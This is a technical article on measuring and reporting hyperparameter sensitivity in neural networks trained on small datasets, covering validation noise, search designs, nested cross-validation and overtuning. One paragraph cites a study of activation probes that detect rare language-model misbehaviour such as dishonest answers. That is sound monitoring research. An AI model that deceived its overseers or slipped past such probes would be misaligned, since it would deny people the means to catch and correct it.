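# Hyperparameter sensitivity in neural networks trained on small datasets: how to measure it and report it

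## What a score from a tuned network does and does not say

Hyperparameter sensitivity is the degree to which a machine-learning model's performance depends on settings chosen before training starts. For a neural network, these settings, called hyperparameters, include the network's size and how fast training changes it. Practitioners usually try many combinations, keep the network that does best on some held-out examples, and publish its score. This mostly works with thousands of held-out examples, but with only twenty or fifty, the chosen network may have scored best largely by chance, and readers can't tell whether it did from that score alone.

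### Networks, settings and splits

A feed-forward network turns a list of input numbers into a prediction through a series of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU layer computes h′ = max(0, Wh + b), where h is the list of incoming numbers, W holds the weights and b holds the biases. The network's depth is the number of hidden layers, which are those between the input and output, and its width is the number of units in each hidden layer.

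Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained networks of this plain type on biology problems. The networks had one to four hidden layers of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units. When they encoded molecules as 2,048 binary digits, the smallest network had about 131,000 weights and biases and the largest had about 1.8 million.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct answers on the training examples, and its gradient gives the direction in which changing each weight raises the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction, replacing w with w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. A learning rate that is too small barely moves the weights in the time available, while one that is too large makes the steps overshoot,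 and the loss may never settle. Weight decay, another common setting, pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step. In practice, most people compute the gradient on a small batch of examples at a time.

A configuration assigns a value to every hyperparameter. The search space is the declared set of ranges from which configurations are drawn, together with the sampling method. Nagarsekar and colleagues drew 48 configurations at a time, with learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.003, and varied the weight decay, depth, width and dropout rate (dropout randomly switches off units during training). The candidate pool is the set of trained networks from which one then chooses. Two runs of the same configuration can still differ because the initial weights and the order of the batches are random. A seed is a number that fixes these random parts so that someone else can repeat the run.

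Researchers normally divide their labelled examples into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for comparing configurations, and a test set used only to score the chosen network. A selection rule uses the validation scores to choose one network, called the validation-selected network. A separate test set is necessary because the best of many noisy validation scores tends to be high partly by chance.

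### How small is small

If a network classifies a new example correctly with probability p, the number of correct answers on m independent validation examples follows a binomial distribution with variance mp(1 − p). The measured accuracy is that number divided by m, so its variance is p(1 − p)/m. The square root of this variance is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/m), which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one. For a network that is right 80% of the time, the standard error is as follows:

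| Validation examples (m) | Standard error at p = 0.8 | Value of one example | 95% interval for a measured 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | 5 points | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 2 points | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 0.5 points | 74% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 0.1 points | 77% to 82% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. This also holds when the network predicts a quantity, since the standard error of the average loss is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the loss across the m examples.

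The last column uses the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, because the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is unreliable on small sets. If a network answers 20 questions out of 20 correctly, the estimated p is 1 and the estimated standard error is zero, so the usual interval shrinks to a single point. Wilson's runs from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows the usual interval collapsing this way on a real 20-question benchmark for language models. In its simulations, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time even at 100 examples. The paper recommends Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one.

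All of this assumes independent examples. Ten scans of one patient carry less information than one scan from each of ten patients, so a table based on the number of scans will understate the error when patients have several scans each.

Choosing between configurations means comparing their scores, and the difference between two scores has its own standard error. When two networks are tested on the same validation examples, they share some of the sampling error, so the noise in the difference comes from the examples where one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose that, of 20 examples, three are classified correctly only by network A and one only by network B. A leads by ten points, and the standard error of that lead is also about ten points.

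Shrinking the training set changes the ranking of architectures less than one might expect. In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained image classifiers, including feed-forward networks of various depths and widths, on training sets ranging from the full dataset down to a few examples per class. They could not find a pair of sufficiently large architectures that clearly changed places as the training set shrank. But they scored these networks on large separate evaluation sets (50,000 images for ImageNet) and averaged over as many as 30 seeds. Someone with only 100 labelled examples has no such evaluation set, so the uncertainty in the table still applies.

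Datasets of that size are ordinary in several fields. Protein engineers measure how well protein variants perform some function (their fitness), and a standard laboratory plate has 96 wells. *Few-shot Protein Fitness Prediction via In-context Learning and Test-time Training* (Teufel, Kollasch and colleagues, 2025) points out that two existing methods need 128 measurements for validation alone, more than a single plate supplies. In medicine, *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that datasets for predictive models are often too small even before splitting, and that researchers rarely justify their size.

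The shortage can be even more extreme. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text). They tested whether a probe could detect misbehaviour so rare that investigators have only a handful of confirmed cases, using spam and dishonest answers as stand-ins. They judged that investigators with only one to ten positive examples to train on could not spare any for validation, so for their main results they fixed the hyperparameters in advance and kept no validation set.

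### Three claims behind one number

A sentence such as "our network reached 80%" often has to carry three different claims:

1. This trained network is right about 80% of the time on new examples of the same kind.
2. This tuning procedure, applied to a dataset of this size, yields networks that are right about 80% of the time.
3. Networks of this kind can do the task (or, where the score is poor, cannot).

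Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, formally distinguish the error of a trained network from the error of the procedure that produced it. Let Err(D) be the expected error, on new examples, of the model that a procedure produces from dataset D. The network's error is Err(D) for the one dataset in hand, while the procedure's error is the average of Err(D) over all datasets of the same size that the same source might have supplied. For a tuned network, that average must also cover the seeds and the configurations that the search happens to draw. Someone deploying a network needs that network's error, while a researcher comparing methods needs the average.

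Evidence for a claim about the trained network is fairly easy to obtain. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list three conditions: the evaluation data must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. An untouched test set meets the first condition, but a validation set no longer does once someone has used it to choose hyperparameters. A test score with a Wilson interval is then enough to support the claim, provided the network is not changed. Bates and colleagues warn that the interval does not carry over to a model retrained on all the data after the test, which is a tempting step when examples are scarce.

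The procedure is harder to assess because one selected network is only a single observation of what the procedure produces, even if a million test examples measure that network's accuracy precisely. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that the sampling of the data, the initial weights and the choice of hyperparameters all affect results markedly. They argue that strong evidence that one algorithm beats another ideally requires many trials across all these sources of variation.

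Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, ran such trials with eight sizes of feed-forward network on MNIST-1D, a small artificial task of classifying short one-dimensional signals that stand for digits. They repeated the whole tuning procedure 30 times for each size. Each time, they drew a new split from 4,000 examples, sampled 30 new configurations with new initial weights, and selected one network on the validation set. The test accuracy of the selected network varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 1.8 to 2.5 points, depending on network size. Part of that spread is noise from the finite test sets, but all of it affects the score from any single run.

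The two best sizes averaged 64.6% and 64.3%. If the scores are roughly normal, a researcher who ran the procedure once for each size would have seen the one with the lower average score higher about 45% of the time. Also, 4,000 examples is far more than a 96-well plate provides.

When the test set is small, a common remedy is to repeat the split several times and average the results, as *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends. This is good advice, but the average describes the training procedure rather than any single network, because each split requires training a new network. The same is true of cross-validation, which divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains ten times with a different part left out each time, and averages the errors on the parts left out. Bates and colleagues prove, for ordinary linear regression, that this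 average is a better estimate of the average error over many datasets than of the error of the specific model fitted to the available data.

Cross-validation also does not remove the uncertainty that comes from a small dataset. The usual formula for a confidence interval treats the errors from the ten folds as independent, but they are correlated because each example is used for both training and testing. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 90 observations and 1,000 input features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

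The remaining claim is about what networks of a given kind can do. A high score on a clean test set shows that one such network can do the task, but this only restates the claim about the trained network. Determining whether another laboratory should expect the same result with a different sample of the same size requires evaluating the procedure, which again takes repeated runs.

A reader can learn even less about a kind of network from a low score. The search space may have missed the settings that work, or training may have stopped too soon. The network may have collapsed to the same output for every input, or the inputs may lack the relevant information. The selection rule may also have passed over a better network in the pool. This happened to Nagarsekar and colleagues on a protein task whose test variants were all fitter than any variant in the training data. The validation-selected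 networks had a mean squared error of 22.92, against 20.58 for the best networks in the same pools, which were typically four times as wide. Selection missed the better networks because of the gap between training and test variants, not because the validation set was small.

Even a large collective effort may not show that a task is impossible. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 submitted models predicted outcomes such as school grades and material hardship for 15-year-olds from a survey of 4,242 families. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction, the best score on any outcome was 0.23. They argue that concluding from this that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable would require models diverse enough and data plentiful enough to come close to the best possible predictor, as well as a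 survey that had measured everything relevant. The sample of families was small for this purpose, given that the survey had 12,942 features.

If testing 160 models is not enough to show that something cannot be done, testing one network selected on validation data certainly isn't. A failed search supports at most the claim that none of the configurations tried, with the given inputs and number of training examples, beat a stated baseline by more than the noise. Even that claim requires the scores of every model in the pool.

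A reader of a good report should learn which configurations the researchers trained, how they chose among them, and how well the chosen network does on new examples, with an interval that does not understate the uncertainty. The reader should also see how much the score changes when the split, the seed or the settings change, and therefore which of the three claims the evidence supports.

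## Fixing the configurations, data splits and rules before training

Anyone who changes the plan after seeing validation scores is selecting on those scores, even if they don't think of it as tuning. With twenty or fifty validation examples, noise can prompt such a change as easily as a real difference can. Before the first run, it is best to decide what claim the runs are meant to support, and then settle the configurations, splits and rules.

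### The claim decides what varies

Testing whether deeper networks do better on a task takes a different experiment from testing whether a tuned network reaches 80%. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, sorts hyperparameters by their role in the question being tested. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the researcher wants to measure. Nuisance hyperparameters must be tuned separately for each value of the scientific ones for the comparison to be fair. Fixed hyperparameters keep one value throughout, so the conclusion may not hold for other values.

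If the claim is about depth, the learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter, because the best learning rate usually changes with the architecture. The activation function can stay fixed at ReLU if the researcher limits the conclusion to ReLU networks. Fixing the weight decay while comparing widths would be a mistake, because the best weight decay typically depends on network size.

Comparisons of network depth usually take the best network at each depth, so each depth needs the same number of tries. Suppose every network has a true accuracy of 80% and is scored on 50 validation examples. If the networks' errors are independent, the best of 20 will score nearly four percentage points higher on average than the best of five. An experiment that tried 20 deep networks and five shallow ones would show a benefit of depth where none exists.

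### Spreading configurations over the search space

A search space needs a range for each hyperparameter and a scale on which to sample it. A logarithmic scale, on which the step from 0.0001 to 0.001 is as long as the step from 0.001 to 0.01, usually suits learning rates. Nagarsekar and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.003. Sampling that range uniformly on a linear scale would put 69% of the learning rates above 0.001, compared with 32% on a logarithmic scale.

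Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that a narrow search range may leave out the settings that work, while a wide one spreads a limited number of runs thinly. Google recommends widening the range if the best configuration lies close to its edge. On a small dataset the best configuration may lie there by chance, so it is safer to check whether scores generally improve towards the edge. Widening the range starts a new search, and the report should give both ranges.

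One way to place configurations within the ranges is a grid, which tries every combination of a few chosen values. Four depths, four widths and three learning rates make 48 configurations, with weight decay and dropout held fixed. Trying three values for each of these five hyperparameters would take 243.

Random sampling draws each hyperparameter independently, so 48 configurations test 48 different learning rates, but they cover the search space unevenly. In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) measure coverage by the largest gap between configurations. With J configurations and d hyperparameters, this gap shrinks roughly as J^(−1/d) for a grid, but their upper bound for random sampling shrinks only as J^(−1/(2d)). With two hyperparameters, halving the gap takes four times as many grid points, while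 halving the bound for random sampling takes sixteen times as many draws.

A Latin hypercube makes random sampling more even. To draw 48 configurations, one divides each hyperparameter's range into 48 slices of equal probability and draws one value from each slice. One then shuffles each hyperparameter's 48 values separately and reads off the first value of every list as the first configuration, the second values as the second, and so on. With four depths, each depth takes up 12 slices and gets exactly 12 networks. But the method balances each hyperparameter only on its own, so a particular combination of depth and width can still be missing:

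| Design for 48 configurations | Networks at each of four depths | Chance that some depth–width pair has no network | Different learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (4 × 4 × 3) | 12 | 0% | 3 |
| Random sampling | usually 6 to 18 | 55% | 48 |
| Latin hypercube | 12 | about 25% | 48 |
| Grid for depth and width, Latin hypercube for the rest | 12 | 0% | 48 |

The last design is best for studying depth and width because it includes three networks for each of the 16 pairs and still varies the learning rate, weight decay and dropout across their full ranges.

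Adaptive methods such as Bayesian optimisation use earlier scores to choose the next configuration. Google recommends them for the final search for a single best configuration, but prefers quasi-random search, another way of filling the space evenly, while the researcher is still learning how the hyperparameters behave. Adaptive search is also a problem for measuring sensitivity, because its configurations cluster around those that scored well early on and the candidate pool no longer represents the search space. On a small dataset, those early scores may have been luck.

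### Seeds, splits and their cost

Each configuration also needs several seeds and several data splits. For 48 configurations, five seeds on each of ten splits make 48 × 5 × 10 = 2,400 training runs. A small feed-forward network often trains on 100 examples within seconds. At ten seconds per run, all 2,400 take less than seven hours on one processor.

Suppose that a configuration's score varies between splits with variance σ²_split and between seeds on the same split with variance σ²_seed. With S splits and K new seeds on each, the variance of the average score is roughly

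σ²_split/S + σ²_seed/(SK).

Fifty splits with one seed each require as many training runs as ten splits with five seeds each, and they give a steadier average. But with only one seed per split, the variation due to the seed can't be measured separately. Two seeds on each of 25 splits are a reasonable compromise. The formula treats the splits as independent although they reuse the same examples, so the gain from adding splits is smaller than calculated.

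Low variance in the selection scores matters because these scores determine which network is chosen. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that it is at least as important as lack of bias. If every configuration's score is three points too low, the ranking doesn't change, but random errors of three points can change it a great deal.

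### From holdout to nested cross-validation

With 100 labelled examples, the holdout method splits the data once, for example into 80 for training and 20 for validation. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts of 20 and leaves out each part in turn, so each configuration is trained five times and has a validation result for all 100 examples. Repeated cross-validation does this again with new divisions and averages the results, so two repeats give the ten splits in the calculation above. *Estimating misclassification error*, a simulation study, describes 10 to 30 repeats as generally accepted practice.

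Examples that belong together, such as several scans of one patient, should stay in the same part of the split. When Sauer and colleagues predicted the daily cost of palliative care, their splits ignored clusters in the data, and by one of their two measures the cross-validated error was too low even without tuning.

The highest validation score is too optimistic to report as an estimate of performance, whichever scheme produces the scores. Suppose that 48 networks guess at random between two classes on 20 validation examples. Each network has a 5.8% chance of getting at least 14 (70%) right. If their guesses are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one network does so. Real networks make correlated errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

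Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, demonstrated this on simulated gene-expression data. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples, with 6,000 features that carried no information about the two classes, and used cross-validation to tune a shrunken centroids classifier and a support vector machine. The true error was 50%, but the lowest cross-validated error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for shrunken centroids and in 38% for the support vector machine.

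Their remedy was nested cross-validation, which treats the whole search as part of training. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea back to earlier work by the statistician Stone. With five outer and five inner parts, it works as follows:

1. Set aside one outer part of 20 examples.
2. Run the complete search on the other 80, with five-fold cross-validation for all 48 configurations, and apply the selection rule.
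3. Train the chosen configuration on the 80 and score it on the 20.
4. Repeat for the other four outer parts and average the five scores.
5. Run the same search on all 100 examples to obtain the network to keep.

Nested cross-validation takes 1,446 trainings with one seed per configuration. With fifty trainings per configuration in every search, it takes about 14,400 trainings, or 40 hours at ten seconds each. On Varma and Simon's data, the nested estimate was very close to the error on independent samples.

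As with ordinary cross-validation, the average from step 4 describes the procedure rather than the network from step 5. The procedure may even select a different configuration in each of the five outer rounds. If it does, the report should include this, because it shows how little the data determine the choice.

Some people save time by using fewer inner folds, reasoning that the inner loop only has to pick a good configuration. Sauer and colleagues used two inner folds, but ten folds in the search that produced their final models. This is risky with 100 examples. With two inner folds, each network trains on 40 examples instead of 64, so the nested score measures a different procedure from the one that produces the final network.

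The bias from reporting the winning score is sometimes small. In the palliative-care example, decision trees were tuned on 362 or 724 observations, at least about ten times as many as Varma and Simon had, and tuning made the ordinary cross-validated error hardly more optimistic. Sauer and colleagues still advise against relying on this error, because nobody can know in advance whether a given search will bias it much.

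### Redrawing the splits for each configuration

Researchers normally score every configuration on the same splits so that the scores share part of the sampling error, but Nagler and colleagues found that drawing a new split for each configuration often leads to a better final choice.

They explain that similar configurations tend to score too high or too low together on a fixed split. If the validation examples happen to favour a mediocre region of the search space, every good configuration may score worse than the ones in that region. When each configuration gets a new split, these chance effects vary separately, and at least one good configuration will probably score well. The drawback is that a bad configuration may also score well by chance. In their large-sample approximation, redrawing a holdout split leaves the noise in each score unchanged but multiplies the covariance between two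 configurations' scores by α, the fraction of the data held out. For a 20% validation set, the covariance falls to a fifth of its fixed-split value.

Redrawing therefore helps most when many configurations are almost equally good and their errors are not strongly correlated. When the errors are strongly correlated, a fixed split raises or lowers all the scores together and mostly preserves the ranking, an advantage that redrawing removes. For k-fold cross-validation, the theory predicts that redrawing has almost no effect, because every example is used for validation once however the data is split.

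Nagler and colleagues tested this with random searches over 500 configurations of four learning algorithms, including a small neural network, on two-class problems with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. They mainly measured the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. By this measure, holdout with redrawn splits did about as well as ordinary five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth as many training runs. For log loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, redrawing usually made results worse on small samples.

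They did not try datasets of 100 examples, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger there. Someone who can run repeated cross-validation has little reason to redraw the splits for each configuration, and shared splits make it easier to compare configurations afterwards. Redrawing is mainly an option when each configuration can be trained only once.

### Selection that nobody records

Early stopping ends training when the validation score stops improving. Many training programs also save a checkpoint, a copy of the network from the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the best validation score. Both use the validation set to choose between versions of the same network. If 48 configurations each train for 100 epochs, the search picks the best of 4,800 scores rather than 48, although scores from neighbouring epochs differ little.

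Google suggests judging each run by the best validation score it reached during training. This does little harm with a large validation set, but with a small one it favours runs whose scores fluctuate. Google's tuning guide lists small validation sets among the causes of such fluctuation, and warns that a run may end on a lucky step. A safer rule for small datasets is to train for a fixed number of epochs, lower the learning rate towards the end, and score the last epoch. If early stopping is necessary, it belongs inside the inner loop of nested cross-validation, where it never uses the outer test data.

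Researchers also tune preprocessing without noticing. Sauer and colleagues argue that how to fill in missing values, whether to trim outliers and which inputs to keep are hyperparameters. Researchers often try several of these options by hand. Sauer and colleagues imitated an inexperienced user who goes through five such choices one at a time and keeps whatever fits the training data best. With 362 observations and a standard tree algorithm, the R² (the share of variance explained) was higher on the training data than on new data by a median of 0.25. Without tuning, the same comparison gave a gap of 0.18. The hand-tuned trees looked about as good as two published models that had been accepted as viable, but no procedure in the study reached a median R² above 0.074 on new data.

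Researchers must also redo any preprocessing that learns from the data, such as scaling by the mean or choosing informative genes, from scratch within each training part. Varma and Simon cite earlier work in which researchers chose the genes on the full dataset before cross-validating. The estimated error was close to zero even when the two classes did not differ.

In *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020), Anand, Wang and colleagues asked 31 people to tune the same image classifier, with the same random seed and up to two hours each. Participants' months of experience had a rank correlation of 0.60 with final test accuracy, and even experts' results could differ by five points. The study was small and covered only one task, with 500 test images, but it suggests that a hand-tuned score depends partly on the tuner's skill. This also matters when rival methods are supposed to get equal tuning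 budgets.

Hand tuning also rules out nested cross-validation in practice, since few people could tune separately for each of five outer folds without remembering what worked in the others. An automatic search over a declared space avoids this problem. Researchers can still use their experience to choose the ranges, provided that it comes from other datasets.

### Whether to retrain on all the data

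After selection, most people retrain the chosen configuration on all the available examples. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* recommends this. With 100 examples, five-fold cross-validation trains each network on only 80, so retraining on all 100 uses a quarter more data.

Retraining on more data usually helps. *Toward Theoretical Guidance for Two Common Questions* (Ram, Gray and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 400 tuning problems with LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. Retraining improved the test result in 260 cases, worsened it in 89 and made no significant difference in 51. The smallest datasets had about 1,000 rows.

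They also propose a rule for deciding. One retrains, measures how far the average loss over all n examples has fallen, and keeps the new model only if the fall exceeds

2B√(2 ln(2(L + 2)/δ)/n),

where B is the largest possible loss, L is the number of configurations and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 100 examples, 48 configurations, δ = 0.05 and a loss of one per wrong answer, the threshold is 0.78. A network that gets all 80 training examples and 16 of the 20 others right can improve by at most 0.04, so the rule would always reject retraining. It is too cautious to be useful at this size.

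Retraining carries an added risk for neural networks because the new run may start from unlucky weights, with no validation examples left for detecting a bad result or deciding when to stop. It helps to fix the number of epochs beforehand, retrain with several seeds, and use the training examples to check that the network has learned something.

The decision also depends on what the claim is about. If it is about one trained network, any retraining has to come before the test. If it is about the tuning procedure, retraining is part of that procedure and should happen in every outer round, as in step 3 above.

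### What to write down in advance

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) provides a template for recording these decisions in two stages. Before training, researchers write down the question, the data, the planned preprocessing, the metric and the baselines. Before testing, they add the final model, its hyperparameters and seeds, and any departures from the plan.

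For a study of hyperparameter sensitivity on a small dataset, the second stage is too late for the search itself. The ranges, the number of runs and the selection rule should be in the first:

| Decision | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How well this tuning procedure does with 100 examples |
| Ranges | Depth 1 to 4; width 64, 128, 256 or 512; learning rate 0.0001 to 0.003 on a logarithmic scale; weight decay and dropout ranges likewise |
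| Sampling | 48 configurations, three for each depth–width pair, the rest by Latin hypercube |
| Runs | Two repeats of five-fold cross-validation, five seeds per split, same splits for all configurations |
| Preprocessing and stopping | Inputs scaled within each training part; 200 epochs; last epoch scored |
| Metric | Accuracy, averaged over all 50 runs of a configuration |
| Tie rule | Fewest weights, then lowest weight decay, then lowest configuration number |
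| Degenerate models | Outputs on the training inputs differ by less than 0.001; counted and kept in all summaries, but not eligible for selection |
| Failed runs | Reported as failures and not restarted with a new seed |
| Final score | Five outer folds, with retraining in each |

The tie rule takes one line. Varma and Simon, for example, chose the setting that used fewer genes when two were equally good. The rule for degenerate models, which give the same or nearly the same output for every input, removes the temptation to rerun only the networks that failed.

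Hofman and colleagues tried their template with six PhD students in machine learning, who had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one plan rather than a list of options. During training, one came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values but kept to the registered one. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six described steps that involved going back to the test data. In the exercise, they could not open the test data until the final stage. A laboratory with a separate test set can impose the same restriction by leaving the test labels with a colleague.

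## How far the selected network varies and how often selection misleads

Suppose that 50 configurations are equally good, each producing a network with a true accuracy of 80%, and that a researcher scores each network on its own 50 validation examples. Each score then has a standard error of 5.66 points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 2.25 × 5.66 = 12.7 points too high. The researcher picks a network that scored nearly 93%, and it is no better than the other 49. (An exact binomial calculation gives 11.7 points, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.)

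### Shared examples and real differences

Scoring all configurations on the same examples, as researchers normally do, makes this inflation smaller. Nearly every network gets the easy examples right and the hardest ones wrong. If a validation set happens to contain many easy examples, all 50 scores rise together, and no configuration gains an advantage. Over many possible validation sets this shared error averages out to zero, so only the errors that differ between networks inflate the best score on average. If the errors of any two scores have correlation ρ, the expected inflation is

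c × √(1 − ρ) × √(p(1 − p)/m),

where c is the expected maximum of the standard normal draws (2.25 for 50 configurations and 3.04 for 500).

Suppose every network gets the same 70% of examples right and the same 10% wrong, and each guesses independently on the remaining 20%. Their accuracy is still 80%, but ρ is now 0.69, and the inflation falls from 12.7 points to 7.1. If all the networks made exactly the same mistakes, there would be no inflation.

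Real configurations also differ in quality, so selection does some good. The table below assumes 50 configurations whose true accuracies are spread around 80% with a standard deviation of three points, and score errors with a correlation of 0.5. All differences are in percentage points:

| Validation examples | Inflation of the best score | True gain over the average configuration | Shortfall from the best configuration | Chance that a configuration two points worse scores higher |
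|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 41% |
| 50 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 36% |
| 200 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 6% |

An untouched test set reveals the inflation but does nothing about the shortfall, because the search has already passed over the better configuration.

The last column shows why the selected network varies so much between repetitions. Even if networks of width 256 are truly two points better than networks of width 64, a comparison of one of each on 50 examples will favour the narrower one more than a third of the time. With dozens of configurations to choose from, a new split will often lead to a different width or depth. The architecture of one selected network is therefore weak evidence about which architecture suits the task.

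In this calculation, choosing the configuration with the highest validation score beats the average configuration, but it may not beat a good default. With 20 validation examples, a default four points better than the average configuration would, on average, outperform the selected one.

### Searches that go backwards

Under the same assumptions, trying 500 configurations instead of 50 on 50 validation examples would improve the chosen network by another 1.4 points on average and add 2.5 points to the inflation. A longer search therefore helps on average, but in a particular search the chosen network can still get worse as the search continues. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) calls this overtuning and measures how often it happens.

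Let λ₁, …, λₜ be the configurations tried so far, and let λ*ₜ be the one among them with the lowest validation error, called the incumbent. Let test(λ) be the true error of the model that configuration λ produces from the available data, which researchers estimate on a separate test set. The definitions are:

- overtuning = test(λ*ₜ) − min{test(λ*₁), …, test(λ*ₜ)}
- relative overtuning = overtuning / (test(λ*₁) − min{test(λ*₁), …, test(λ*ₜ)})
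- test regret = test(λ*ₜ) − min{test(λ₁), …, test(λₜ)}

Overtuning compares the final choice only with earlier incumbents, while test regret compares it with every configuration tried. A short search shows the difference:

| Configuration | Validation error | Test error | Becomes the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 32% | yes |
| 2 | 26% | 25% | yes |
| 3 | 28% | 23% | no |
| 4 | 22% | 27% | yes |
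| 5 | 20% | 28% | yes |

The search ends with configuration 5, although configuration 2, an earlier incumbent, had a test error three points lower, so the overtuning is three points. The search had earlier reduced the test error by seven points, from 32% to 25%, so the relative overtuning is 3/7, or 0.43. The test regret is five points because configuration 3, which never became the incumbent, had a test error five points lower than configuration 5. A relative overtuning above 1 means that the search ended with a configuration that had a higher test error than the first one it tried.

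Overtuning depends on the order in which the search tries configurations. If configuration 5 had come first, it would have remained the incumbent throughout and overtuning would have been zero, but the test regret would still have been five points. A search that tries only one configuration always has zero overtuning, however bad that configuration is. Schneider and colleagues therefore warn against comparing tuning methods by overtuning alone.

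Relative overtuning has been calculated for searches from seven published collections of results. In one collection, each search covered 62,208 configurations of a feed-forward network with two hidden layers. Another typically covered 29 configurations per search, but spanned 176 classification datasets and many kinds of model. About 60% of searches showed no overtuning, 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1, and about 10% had a relative overtuning above 1.

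These shares leave out the 38.5% of searches in which the test score never improved by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1 for accuracy). The denominator of relative overtuning is zero or tiny in those searches, so the ratio is undefined or unstable. The 10% is therefore a share of the searches in which tuning improved the test score by more than 0.001 at some point. The share among all searches is hard to say, because many of those left out probably had little to gain or lose, but they also include any search that started with its best incumbent and then moved to a worse one.

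Noise in the test scores also affects the figures, because overtuning is calculated by subtracting the lowest of several measured test errors, which tends to be too low. Even with 5,000 test examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.57 points, so some of the smaller cases of overtuning may not be real. On a test set of 50 examples, the measure would mostly reflect noise.

The collection with 62,208 configurations per search showed almost no overtuning, while two others showed it in more than half of their searches and had a relative overtuning above 1 in more than 15%. In two collections that compared many kinds of model, neural networks were more prone to overtuning than gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.

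### What reduces overtuning

One of the seven collections comes from the study of redrawn splits by Nagler and colleagues, which used datasets of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples. Schneider and colleagues used 14,400 of its random searches, each over 500 configurations. Each of the ten problems had another 5,000 examples for testing. The learning algorithms included a feed-forward network whose layers narrow towards the output, and the elastic net, a linear model.

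They fitted a logistic regression for the probability of any overtuning, and linear regressions for its relative size and for the test regret. The reference case is an elastic net with 500 examples and a single 80/20 holdout split. The table converts the coefficients into factors, where an odds ratio of 0.5 means that the odds (the probability of overtuning divided by the probability of none) are half as large:

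| Change from the reference case | Odds ratio for any overtuning | Factor for relative overtuning where there is some | Change in test regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.32 | 3.38 | +1.2 points |
| 1,000 examples | 0.76 | 0.88 | −0.5 points |
| 5,000 examples | 0.53 | 0.66 | −1.0 points |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.75 | 0.73 | −0.6 points |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.62 | 0.61 | −0.7 points |

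Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities, so it helps to look at the probabilities too. For a neural network tuned for accuracy on a typical problem from this set, with 500 examples and a holdout split, the fitted probability of overtuning at the end of the search is 64%. Replacing the holdout split with five repeats of five-fold cross-validation lowers it to 52%, and keeping the holdout split but using 5,000 examples lowers it to 48%. Repeated cross-validation therefore gives much of the reduction that ten times as much data would, but it takes 25 training runs per configuration instead of one.

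The fitted test regret for the same network is 2.3 points with a holdout split and 1.6 points with repeated cross-validation. The final validation score is about 4.8 points too high with holdout and 1.9 points too high with repeated cross-validation. With 500 equally good configurations and independent errors on 100 validation examples, the score would be about 12 points too high at a true accuracy of 80%. The 4.8 points seen with holdout is smaller, as one would expect when networks share many of their mistakes and differ in quality.

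These regressions have no interaction terms, so they assume, for example, that repeated cross-validation multiplies the odds by 0.62 for every algorithm and every dataset size. Schneider and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and it doesn't cover datasets with fewer than 500 examples. The trend suggests that overtuning is more common with 100 examples, but extending the fitted line that far would be guesswork.

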